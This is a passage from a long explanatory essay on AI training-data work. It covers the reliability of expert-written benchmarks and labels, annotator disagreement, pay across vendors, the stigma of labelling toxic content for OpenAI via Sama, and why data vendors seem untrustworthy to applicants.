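| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 64.1 | 34.6 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 67.0 | 58.1 |

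*MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic AI system, gives the doctors' overall score as 43.7 out of 100. That is surprisingly low, given that other doctors wrote the rubrics. Part of the reason is that OpenAI deliberately chose difficult examples. The scoring deducted points for answers over 2,000 characters, so the models didn't win just by writing more. But the version of GPT-5.4 made for clinicians scored almost 30 points more on documentation than the same model alone. Such a large gain with the same model suggests that the score depends heavily on knowing what kind of document the graders want. *MDIA* also warns of a possible conflict of interest when the company behind a test also sells models.

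These results don't show that the doctors who wrote the rubrics lacked skill. Companies pay data workers mostly to recognise what is missing from an answer, which is a separate ability from writing a complete one.

*ClinConsensus* uses 2,500 cases that experts selected from real Chinese medical practice, with the patients' identities removed. Unlike HealthBench, which simply adds up points, it requires an answer to cover enough of the criteria together, so strength in one area can't fully compensate for a failure in another.

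### How experts get things wrong

Even well-qualified experts can produce poor work. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, according to the University of Sydney (2026). In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, found that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

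The organisers' own checks gave lower figures, though even these are high for an answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports disagreement among experts of 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The organisers' checks measured something slightly different, since an expert may disagree with an answer that no published paper contradicts, or accept one that a paper does contradict.

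The organisers probably made the problem worse by choosing questions that leading models could not answer, because a model also appears to fail when the official answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong official answers. If models can answer 90% of the other 950, the organisers keep 95 of those and nearly all of the 50 with wrong answers. About a third of the final set then has wrong answers, compared with 5% of the questions submitted.

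A later check of all 2,500 exam questions, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found many more problems. Specialists at Alibaba and outside it, using models as a further check, approved 668 questions without changes, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The corrections covered vague wording and faulty notation as well as wrong answers, so 1,143 is not a count of expert mistakes. But on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong, the scores of eight leading models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the correction, because the models had been losing marks for right answers.

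The professionals' work for GDPval went through several rounds of review, while reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had a few minutes per question. A company that pays experts may still get bad data if it doesn't also pay for the time to check their work.

### Why qualified people disagree

Some disagreement remains even when experts have time. The professionals who graded GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. For comparison, the paper cites a finding that pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, agreed on 75.3% of breast biopsies but only 48% of a borderline type.

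Little of the variation in the grades came from some physicians being careless or unusually strict. The identity of the physician explained 2.4% of it, the criterion explained another 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians whose grades stood out, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a vendor could not have solved the problem by dismissing its worst graders.

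The physicians mostly agreed about very good and very bad answers and split over those in between. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked information or had unclear wording. Real medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because doctors can agree that nobody knows the answer. Missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation, so adding it would reduce the disagreement only a little.

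Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble with labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Suppose workers must mark insulting comments, and one comment reads "Nice work, genius." A worker who clicks the wrong button has made an error. If the instructions don't mention sarcasm, the task is ambiguous. If the comment refers to a photograph that the workers can't see, it may be impossible to tell whether it is an insult. Two workers who understand the comment and the instructions may still disagree about how rude it is, and people who have often had the phrase aimed at them may take it differently.

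More careful work would prevent only the wrong click. Better instructions would fix the ambiguity, and including the photograph would let workers give a label they otherwise couldn't. For the last two sources of disagreement, there may be no single correct answer, and a company that forces one throws information away. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 research papers and argues that the field too often treats disagreement as noise. One study in the review found that people were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group.

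Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right either. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators may share a mistaken assumption or misread an instruction in the same way. In the example of five workers who are each right 45% of the time, a worker sides with the majority 61% of the time when giving the right answer and 76% of the time when giving the wrong one. A vendor that ranked workers by how often they agreed with others would reward the mistakes. Munir and colleagues also describe workers in insecure jobs who give the answer they think the client wants, because an honest one might cost them money.

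### The case that human skill no longer matters

A sceptic could accept that data work once took skill but doubt that the skill still matters. Models may label better than crowds, many workers may secretly pass their tasks to a model, and companies may need an expert's knowledge only once.

The claim about models is largely true for grading. On GDPval, an automatic grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the professionals agreed with one another. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Both graders date from 2025, and current models are much stronger. Neither comparison included ordinary workers, but few of them could grade a medical answer that well.

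However, someone has to produce the labels used to measure how good the model is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens when people see a model's suggestions first. They recruited 410 online workers to label extracts from community discussions, which in the main test were about health and vaccines in New York. Some workers saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and others worked unaided. Five workers labelled each extract, and the researchers kept any label that at least three chose.

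The suggestions did not make anyone faster. On the New York extracts, unaided workers took 54 seconds per extract, while those with suggestions took between 66 and 91 seconds, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. The workers with suggestions felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions so often that the final labels changed. Schroeder and colleagues found that the models scored significantly higher when tested against these labels than against the unaided ones. The extracts often had several reasonable answers, so the workers may not have been wrong to accept a suggestion. Even so, a company that asks people to check a model's labels, and then tests the model against the checked labels, will overrate the model. Unaided human judgement is still useful for testing a model, even where the model is usually right.

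The claim about secret use also has some support. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowds. Forty-four of the 100 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. Because this figure counts researchers, it doesn't show what share of workers use models, but two earlier studies they cite come closer to measuring that. One estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on models to write text. In the other, 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted to using them for open questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of Velutharambath and colleagues' survey.

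Nobody can reliably detect answers written with AI. The 44 researchers mostly looked for a style that seemed typical of AI or for suspiciously fast work, and only five had used detection software. Seven had withheld payment from workers they suspected, so someone who writes quickly and formally could lose pay for honest work.

Secret use of models is especially harmful to majority votes, which depend on workers making separate mistakes. In the earlier example, five workers are each right 70% of the time. If two of them paste in the answer of the same model, which is also right 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 78%. If three do it, they always outvote the other two, so accuracy falls to 70% and the company pays five people for one model's answer. This is a good reason to distrust cheap crowds, but it is weak evidence that the work takes no skill, because the harder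 questions may well be the ones that tempt people to ask a model.

The survey also doesn't show how often experts use models in secret. It covered academic research, mostly on open platforms, whereas the lawyers and physicians who work for vendors go through more checks. These experts may also have more to lose if a vendor catches them, though they may be better at hiding their use of models.

The idea that companies use expertise once and discard it is true of particular contributions. A company can keep using a rubric to score answers long after the expert who wrote it has left. An expert's advantage over the models can also disappear quickly. In OpenAI's tests, doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, newer models' unedited answers scored higher than doctors' answers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors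 in medical benchmark* reports.

OpenAI nevertheless kept asking doctors for more help. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, with a new review every few minutes. A company spokesperson told Becker's that many of the physicians who worked on HealthBench later helped to develop ChatGPT Health. Becker's' *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* puts the size of the later group at 260. If a group of that size had done all the reviews, each physician would have checked about 2,700 answers on average. OpenAI has an obvious interest in stressing medical supervision, but these figures indicate that it consulted doctors repeatedly.

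Ordinary labelling has become easier to replace, and an expert's work on one project may soon be out of date. But developers still need people who can judge answers near the limit of what models can do. Because that limit keeps moving, a doctor whose judgement was valuable in 2024 may have to find subtler faults in 2026 to earn the same fee.

### What pay shows about skill

Vendors usually advertise higher rates for specialised work. On December 5, 2026, the median of 3,262 advertised rates was $50 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which collects adverts from vendors' job boards. The same site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 for coding, with most jobs between $35 and $140. *The AI Training Rate Card*, also from AITraining.jobs, gives a median of $90 for both maths and science jobs and red-teaming, but those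 two figures cover only jobs open to US residents.

| Field | Highest platform median per hour | Lowest platform median per hour | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

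A tenfold gap in accountants' pay between platforms is unlikely to reflect a tenfold difference in skill. Some of the gap comes from where the platforms hire, since the table covers jobs in all countries. But even for jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one in a typical kind of work. In the broad category of law, medicine and finance, the ratio was 12.5, with $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Part of that may reflect differences in the work, because the category could include both a specialist surgeon and someone who checks invoices. The rest depends on things like how urgently a client needs the data and how much the vendor keeps.

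Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants, describes basic labelling as "simple work, low pay". The adverts don't always fit that description. One platform offered $11 an hour for expressive speech in Vietnamese, while another offered $43 an hour for general data annotation. The Vietnamese job needs a fluent speaker with some ability to perform, while the general job may need no special knowledge. The Vietnamese rate probably depends more on wages in Vietnam and how many people can do the job than on how hard it is.

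Pay is the best evidence for one of the four meanings of skill, being hard to replace. It is weaker evidence of a credential, since a lawyer could see an offer of $20 or $141, and the weakest evidence of judgement and practice. Joe's $10 for eight hours of labelling was the going rate for work that many people nearby could learn, however good at it he became.

Official statistics don't settle whether annotation is skilled work. CS Recruiters' *Data Annotation Specialist · 2027 Salary Guide* notes that no US government wage series measures annotation jobs, so it uses the median for data entry clerks, which is $41,340 a year, or about $20 an hour for full-time work. This may be reasonable for general labelling, but it assumes that annotation resembles data entry, and it would badly underestimate what a physician earns for writing rubrics. Government figures also cover employees, while many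 annotators are contractors. A contractor who sees an advert for $180 an hour can't tell from the rate how long the project will last.

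## Why the work carries a stigma

A job carries a stigma when people think less of someone for doing it. *A Day in Their Shoes* (2025), a paper on reducing such prejudice, describes stigma as a process in which people label workers negatively, stereotype them and shut them out. Lower-paid jobs don't always carry more stigma. Many people admire badly paid nurses and look down on debt collectors who earn more.

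### Dirty work

In 1951 the American sociologist Everett Hughes wrote about "dirty work", meaning jobs that others find degrading. According to New Statesman (2021), he argued that every society depends on some people to do unethical work, and that everyone else looks away to avoid feeling responsible. His most extreme case was the Holocaust. The magazine's everyday examples include slaughterhouse workers and prison guards, who are both victims of this arrangement and participants in it.

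In *How can you do it?* (1999), Ashforth and Kreiner built on Hughes's idea to explain how people in such jobs manage to think well of themselves. They distinguished physical, social and moral taint. Data work fits each category only partly.

| Taint | Where it comes from | Closest match in data work | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Dirt, death or danger | Reading or watching repellent material | Workers touch nothing dirty, and most tasks involve no such material |
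| Social | Serving stigmatised people, or being servile | Low standing beside engineers | Workers seldom meet the client, and people may overlook them more than despise them |
| Moral | Acts that seem sinful, deceptive or confrontational | Training a model to replace colleagues, or posing as someone else in a chat | Many tasks harm nobody, and people disagree about the rest |

Taint depends on what other people think. *Contextualizing Dirty Work*, a later paper by Ashforth and Kreiner, compares how a morgue attendant and surgeons treated their bloodstained gowns. The attendant always took his off before entering the staff cafeteria, but surgeons often kept theirs on, probably because people take blood on a surgeon as a sign of a life saved.

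Ashforth and Kreiner add that a job becomes dirty work once a "critical mass" of observers sees it that way. Data work may not have reached that point, because most people have never watched anyone do it. In Kenya, the work is common. The driver who took the host of 404 Media's *What It's Like to Be a Data Labeler Training AI* to the interview was also a data labeller, and the host says people there see it as tech work.

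### Labelling toxic text for OpenAI

The best-documented case of labellers working with repellent material is a project that OpenAI gave to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the project in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME article based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

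GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on text scraped from the internet and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. OpenAI wanted a second program to recognise and filter out such text, and needed labelled examples to train it. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers read them, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

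OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay it $12.50 an hour. Sama said the rate also had to cover its infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Sama and its workers disagreed about the conditions.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
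| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 a shift, a worker had just over two minutes for each, while Sama's figure would allow nearly eight. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty.

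All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read about, and called the experience "torture". Four accounts are too few to show how many of their colleagues were affected, but the companies did not dispute what the passages contained.

In February 2022 Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI under a separate pilot project. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

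Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Managers told staff that the company did not want to expose them to such content again. Some workers replied that they supported their families with the job. Most workers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs.

Four employees said managers had also given them another reason. On 14 February TIME had published an investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, in which moderators watched videos of executions and child abuse to decide what the site should remove. A Lufthansa subsidiary then asked Sama to delete any mention of the subsidiary from Sama's website, and later stopped using Sama. Hughes might have recognised this reaction, since the subsidiary distanced itself only after the work became public.

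### Moderators' claims of psychological harm

Former Facebook moderators in Kenya have since sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. In December 2024, The Guardian reported that a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder.

The diagnoses formed part of the moderators' legal case and had no comparison group, so they cannot show how common the disorder is among all moderators or how much of it the job caused. The moderators watched videos, whereas OpenAI's teams mostly read text. However, the two groups overlap, as 404 Media reports that many Kenyans switch between moderation and data labelling.

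### Posing as someone else in intimate chats

Michael Geoffrey Asia, the general secretary of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told 404 Media that he once held three such jobs at the same time. He had borrowed money to treat his child's cancer. By day he labelled images and videos at Sama for about $240 a month before tax. At night he tagged pornography for a client he could not identify, adding 12 to 15 search terms to every second of video. He did this for eight months, then needed six months of therapy. He said one video showed a 13-year-old and that he had nobody to report it to.

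Between those two jobs, Asia chatted with lonely people who paid for company. He ran several invented characters at once, such as a 24-year-old lesbian student in California and a 30-year-old gay man in Florida. When he took over a conversation that was days old, he had to read back through it so the customer would not notice the change. He had a minute or two to write each reply, which had to reach a minimum length. Many of the replies were sexual. He later wrote that he felt he was losing himself in the role.

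Asia believes that the company used his messages to train AI companions. It stored every message under a code, and he noticed that some replies on these platforms came instantly from bots. But he also points out that the company needed the stored messages to calculate his pay and settle disputes, so storing them doesn't prove that it trained AI on them.

This job had a moral taint as well as a physical one, because it involved deceiving vulnerable people. Asia took part in the deception, but he was a father in debt who said he "didn't have an option".

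### Whether workers get a warning

People can refuse disturbing work only if they know what it contains. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks with sensitive content, 16 in industry and seven in universities. They found no common standard for warnings. One designer listed keywords such as "toxicity", told workers that a task contained hate speech and explained why it might upset them. Another said only that there might be sensitive or controversial material, and a third assumed that people who use the internet had already seen such content.

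Designers had practical reasons to give workers little warning. A warning can shrink the pool of workers and change their answers. For example, telling people to expect bias in a job advert spoils a test of whether they notice it. One designer switched off a filter that would have limited the task to people who had agreed to see sensitive content, because the filter seemed to make workers' reactions less raw.

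Others thought warnings improved the data. One noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly. Another believed considerate designers earn a good reputation and attract more careful workers. These are impressions rather than measurements, and both sides could be right about different tasks.

Protections for workers were sometimes weak. One designer told workers that they could stop at any time, but they lost their pay if they did. Another designer's company had guidelines on warnings but did not punish anyone for ignoring them.

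These findings may make the industry look better than it is, because people who volunteer for an interview about risks probably take more care than most. They also come mainly from open platforms such as Prolific, and vendors such as Surge AI publish little about how they warn workers. In a follow-up study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and Yang (2025) asked 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three platform representatives to help design better warnings.

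Warnings also affect how much blame workers deserve. Ashforth and Kreiner note that where people seem free to choose their jobs, outsiders blame those in low-status dirty work for choosing badly. *Locating Risk* opens with a scenario, pieced together from real reports, in which someone accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages to a suicide hotline. Nobody could reasonably say that this person chose to read those messages, because the task's title gave no warning of them.

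### Low standing beside engineers

Most data workers never see anything repellent, but their work still has little prestige within the AI industry. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They worked on systems for fields such as health and conservation, where bad data can do serious harm, yet the paper calls data the "most under-valued and de-glamorised aspect of AI".

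They trace this to incentives. Developers win recognition for inventing models, while organisations treat data work as routine operations. Neglecting data does harm, and 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes further problems later.

These interviews took place before ChatGPT and concern how AI professionals value different parts of their own work. They don't measure what engineers think of annotators. Developers have since spent billions of dollars on data from vendors, so they clearly value the data more than they did, but they may not think better of the people who make it.

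The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri gave another explanation in their book *Ghost Work* (2019). They use the term for human labour that apps and websites depend on but users assume is automated. In their account, automation doesn't end this labour, because each time software takes over a task, companies need people for the next thing it can't do. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) cites a related argument by the researchers Miceli and Posada that undervaluing data work feeds the demand for more and cheaper data, and that hiding the work makes AI look fully automated.

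People can't look down on workers they don't know exist, so invisibility differs from stigma, but it can still hurt a career. In *Data Work in Egypt*, some workers tied their self-worth to their platform ratings, and some believed that hiding their degrees would help them get tasks. One asked whether to stop mentioning an engineering degree.

Graduates who do data work may later have a reason to hide it. According to UT Austin News' *Accepting a Job Below One's Skill Level Can Adversely Affect Future Employment* (2016), the sociologist David Pedulla found that employers penalise applicants who have taken jobs below their skill level, because these applicants seem less committed or less competent.

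Many people in dirty jobs protect their self-respect with the help of colleagues. Ashforth and Kreiner argue that stigma encourages a strong workplace culture, in which workers stress the value of what they do and give less weight to outsiders' opinions. Sama's staff could do this because they shared an office. This is harder for someone who works alone at home and has promised not to discuss the job.

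### Training one's own replacement

Professionals who train AI face the accusation that they are helping to put their own colleagues out of work. In *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*, Tangermann calls such work for Mercor "ghoulish". The article draws on interviews by The Wall Street Journal. Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, told the newspaper that she jokes with friends about training AI to take her job.

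The charge rests on four premises:

1. Experts' examples and rubrics make models better at the experts' kind of work.
2. Employers will use the better models to employ fewer people.
3. Each expert's contribution makes a difference to that result.
4. It is wrong to take money for helping to put colleagues out of work.

Experts almost certainly improve the models, since companies pay them to do so, but the effect on employment is less certain. If AI makes legal advice cheaper, people may buy more of it, and lawyers may keep their jobs. The moral premise that it is wrong to help automate other people's work also needs support, because few people condemn the engineers who designed cash machines, which took over part of bank clerks' work.

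Some workers reply that they need the money. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024, now critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor. Needing the money is a good excuse, but workers who give it concede that the work may need excusing. It is also a much stronger excuse for an unemployed person than for a doctor who earns $180 an hour on top of a salary.

Others do the work because it interests them, like Lewis, who enjoyed tricking chatbots into giving dangerous advice. This explains why someone would take the job, but it doesn't refute any of the four premises.

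Valdes-Dapena also argues that refusing would achieve nothing, because AI would carry on without him. Tangermann reports him saying that he hadn't invented AI and wasn't going to "uninvent it". He concedes that AI may take the jobs and denies only that his own part matters, which is probably right. If a vendor needs 200 journalists and 5,000 apply, it can easily replace one who refuses. But the argument doesn't work for a whole profession, because if nearly all 5,000 refused, the vendor would struggle to find 200. It is also weak for someone who is hard to replace, such as a speaker of a rare language. And it won't persuade people who think taking part is wrong whatever the effect. One Egyptian data worker refuses any task that conflicts with their morals, although somebody else will presumably do it.

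A doctor could reply that patients will ask chatbots for advice anyway, so it is better for experts to check the answers. This is in tension with the claim that one person's refusal changes nothing. Both can be true only if the company would still build the model without good doctors, but build it worse. A doctor who gives this reply also accepts that the model will do some of a doctor's work, and a safer model may well replace more of it.

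Sara Kubik, a lawyer who works for Mercor, doubts that AI can replace people wholesale, and said that the job had "taught me the limitations of AI". But companies pay experts to find these limitations so that developers can remove them, and her argument weakens each time they do.

Some of these workers, such as Katya, the former marketing writer, had already lost their work to AI before they began training it, so "training your replacement" does not quite describe what they do. Refusing to train AI could no longer save Katya's old job, though her choice might still affect other writers.

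*Dirty Work and Dirtier Work* (Ashforth and Kreiner, 2014) argues that people tend to see physical and social dirty work as "more necessary than evil", but moral dirty work as "more evil than necessary". If that holds for data work, a well-paid lawyer who trains a legal model could face harsher criticism than someone who labelled toxic text in Nairobi, because the labelling, though more unpleasant, protected ChatGPT's users.

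### Whether stigma is paid for

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that disagreeable jobs have to pay more than pleasant ones that need the same skill. One of his examples was the public executioner, who earned more for the amount of work he did than any common tradesman. Economists call the extra pay a compensating differential.

Suppose labelling street scenes pays $20 an hour and labelling violent videos takes the same skill. A worker who would give up $6 an hour to avoid the videos will label them only for $26 or more. If too few people will label the videos for $20, the employer has to raise the rate until enough people accept.

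A worker who can't get the pleasanter job will accept much less. If the only alternative is casual work at $5 an hour, $11 is enough, which is $6 more than the casual work pays but $9 less than people earn for labeling street scenes. The theory also assumes that workers know what they are agreeing to. An employer who gives a disturbing task a harmless title may find workers for it at the ordinary rate.

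Sama did pay its junior labellers extra for the explicit content, adding around $70 a month to a basic salary of about $170, an increase of 41%. If they worked 20 shifts a month and read 150 to 250 passages in each, the bonus came to about two cents per passage. Even with it, their take-home pay started at $1.32 an hour, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Some of them still objected to the project ending, as the theory predicts for people whose alternatives are worse.

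Asia told 404 Media that workers abroad received $30 an hour just for training tasks, while Kenyans trained without pay. He heard this from friends, so the figure may not be typical. But if the gap is anything like that large, pay depends far more on where people live than on how unpleasant the task is.

In the adverts on AITraining.jobs, the median rate for Americans was the same for red-teaming as for maths and science, so the red-teaming rate could reflect skill, unpleasantness or both.

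A stigma may also cost workers money after they leave the job. *'Dirty job' stigma costs workers $100K in earnings over career lifetime* (Alsup, 2026) reports on research led by Junhui Yang at the University of Florida, which found that people with a history of dirty work earned an average of 7% less a year in later jobs than people without one. Each additional year of dirty work predicted a further 1% drop in later income. The researchers estimated that an average earner would lose about $104,000 over a career.

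People who take dirty jobs may differ from others in ways that also lower their later pay. To examine employers' role, the researchers asked 300 managers to assess job candidates. The managers rated candidates who had held dirty jobs as a worse fit and were less likely to recommend them for an interview. When managers did offer these candidates a job, the salary averaged $1,877 less than for equally qualified candidates. That would be about 3% of a $60,000 salary, so managers' prejudice may explain only part of the 7%.

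The Florida researchers' examples include janitors, prison guards, debt collectors and special education teachers, but no data workers. The penalty could be smaller for data work because many managers have never heard of it, or larger for a professional whose former colleagues see the work as a betrayal.

Even a small pay penalty could cancel out a bonus. A junior labeller who spent five months on OpenAI's text would have received about $350 extra. If the experience then reduced a $170 monthly salary by 7%, the labeller would lose about $12 a month, and the losses would equal the bonus after about two and a half years. The 7% figure is for American workers, so it may not apply in Kenya.

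Workers can avoid some of the penalty by keeping quiet about the work. In one of the Florida studies, 53% had hidden or misrepresented their dirty work, and 34% felt shame or had lost self-respect because of it. Confidentiality agreements make data work easy to hide, but they stop workers from getting credit for it. The researchers advise people to tell employers what skills a dirty job required, but this is hard for someone who can't describe the project.

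### The industry's claims to prestige

Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, has predicted that training AI will become a prestigious career. Vendors already use the titles "expert", "tutor" and "fellow" for some workers who might once have been called annotators.

Other industries have become more respectable in this way. In *Contextualizing Dirty Work*, Ashforth and Kreiner describe how American tattooists became "tattoo artists" and their parlours became "studios". But the industry also promoted hygiene and apprenticeships, and states set minimum standards. Cosmetic surgeons were even more successful. They standardised their methods, allied themselves with the American Medical Association and set up professional bodies that issued credentials.

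Data work has the new titles but little else that would raise its standing. Vendors test applicants, but these private tests lack the wide recognition of a medical licence. Unlike tattoo artists, many data workers also can't show people their work, or even name the client.

Workers have begun to propose their own standards. The Data Labelers Association, which had almost 870 members when Asia spoke to 404 Media, has drawn up a model contract and a code of conduct. Asia wants starting pay in Kenya to be between $5 and $8 an hour, and wants workers to help draft the confidentiality agreements they sign.

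Even if Chen is right, the moral criticism may continue. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a review of how researchers use those three words, lists surgeons and lobbyists as dirty workers with high prestige. AI trainers could likewise become well known and well paid while others still accuse them of destroying jobs.

Companies may have to pay more for a job because it lacks prestige, so high pay alone would not prove Chen right. It would be better evidence if people with good alternatives chose to train AI and stayed for years. Many now start after a layoff or do the work at night on top of another job. Researchers could also repeat the Florida experiment with two equally qualified candidates, one of whom had spent two years writing rubrics. If managers offered that candidate the higher salary, Chen's prediction would look much stronger.

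## Why data vendors have a reputation for seediness

A business seems seedy when people see signs, such as an unfamiliar company name or a promise that keeps changing, that it is hiding something or taking advantage of somebody. These impressions can be wrong, because a company can look seedy without breaking any law, or look respectable, with a good office and a famous founder, while cheating its staff for years.

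Seediness is different from illegality, exploitation and danger, though people often confuse them. A court decides whether a vendor has broken the law. A vendor exploits people if it takes unfair advantage of their weak position, and it can do so openly, for instance by offering $3 an hour where there is no other work and paying on time. Labelling violent text can harm people even if their employer is honest about what it contains.

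### How much a sign proves

A sign counts against a vendor only if dishonest vendors show it more often than honest ones. Suppose an applicant believes that one vendor in five is dishonest (odds of 1 to 4), then learns that a particular vendor uses an AI to interview applicants. If 80% of dishonest vendors and 60% of honest ones do this, the odds that this vendor is dishonest rise by a factor of 80/60, to 1 to 3, which raises the probability from 20% to 25%.

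The applicant then learns that the vendor deletes complaints from its online forum. If half of dishonest vendors and a tenth of honest ones do that, the odds that this vendor is dishonest rise fivefold, to 5 to 3, or about 63%. The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two habits are unrelated among honest vendors and among dishonest ones, but some signs clearly deserve much more weight than others.

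Most vendors share the trade's oddest habits, such as using code names, so these habits do little to help someone choose between Mercor and Surge AI. But they make the whole trade look worse than hospitals or law firms, which normally tell new staff who they work for.

### Applicants who can't tell good vendors from bad

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what happens to a market when buyers cannot see quality. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. In the main example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners will sell at any price equal to or above their car's quality, and buyers would pay one and a half times the quality if they could see it.

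At a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 1 or below, which average 0.5. Buyers value a car of that average quality at 0.75, so they won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners withdraw the better cars, the average falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

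An applicant for data work, like a buyer who can't inspect the goods, can't tell an honest vendor from a dishonest one. Suppose two vendors advertise $40 an hour. The honest one pays that for every hour of work, while the other leaves so much time unpaid that its workers earn $16 for each hour they work. An applicant who thinks half of all vendors are honest expects $28 on average, and will turn both down for an ordinary job at $30, even though the honest vendor would have paid $40. Advertising $45 won't help the honest vendor, because the dishonest one can advertise $45 too.

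The honest vendor also pays two and a half times as much as its rival for an hour of work, so it is under pressure to copy the rival or close. If honest vendors shrink to a quarter of the market, applicants expect only $22, and more of them leave. For Akerlof, the major harm of dishonesty is that it drives out legitimate business, in addition to cheating customers.

The data trade has not collapsed. Mercor's revenue is growing quickly, and thousands of people apply for its projects. Someone with no other job will accept an expected $22, or even a guaranteed $16. But people with good alternatives will probably stay away, including many of the experts vendors most want.

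Akerlof's remedies include guarantees and brand names. A vendor could guarantee a minimum number of paid hours, or a fee if the client cancels, and a dishonest vendor could not keep that promise without giving up its advantage. Brand names help because people who have a bad experience can avoid the name and warn their friends.

Ratings by outsiders may also help. Fairwork, a research project at the University of Oxford, scores employers on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Only six of the 16 online work platforms it rated in 2025 had contracts that fairly reflected the work, according to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing*. But eight platforms had made 56 changes since 2023 after dealing with Fairwork, so at least some companies care about their score.

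### Other names and unnamed clients

Vendors often make it hard for workers to use a brand name in this way. Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026) reports that Surge AI has a separate name for its work platform, Data Annotation Tech, as Scale AI does with Remotasks. Written for The Verge and New York Magazine, it is the English original of the article on Katya, the former marketing writer, and draws on interviews with more than 30 workers.

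A separate brand for workers can make warnings about a company less effective. *Behind the AI boom, the armies of overseas workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* (Tan and Cabato, 2023) reported low and withheld pay among people in the Philippines who worked for Scale AI. Someone who had heard only that Scale AI was a bad employer could still have signed up with Remotasks, its brand for workers. Using a separate brand isn't necessarily deceitful, though. Hotel groups run several chains, and few guests feel cheated when they find out.

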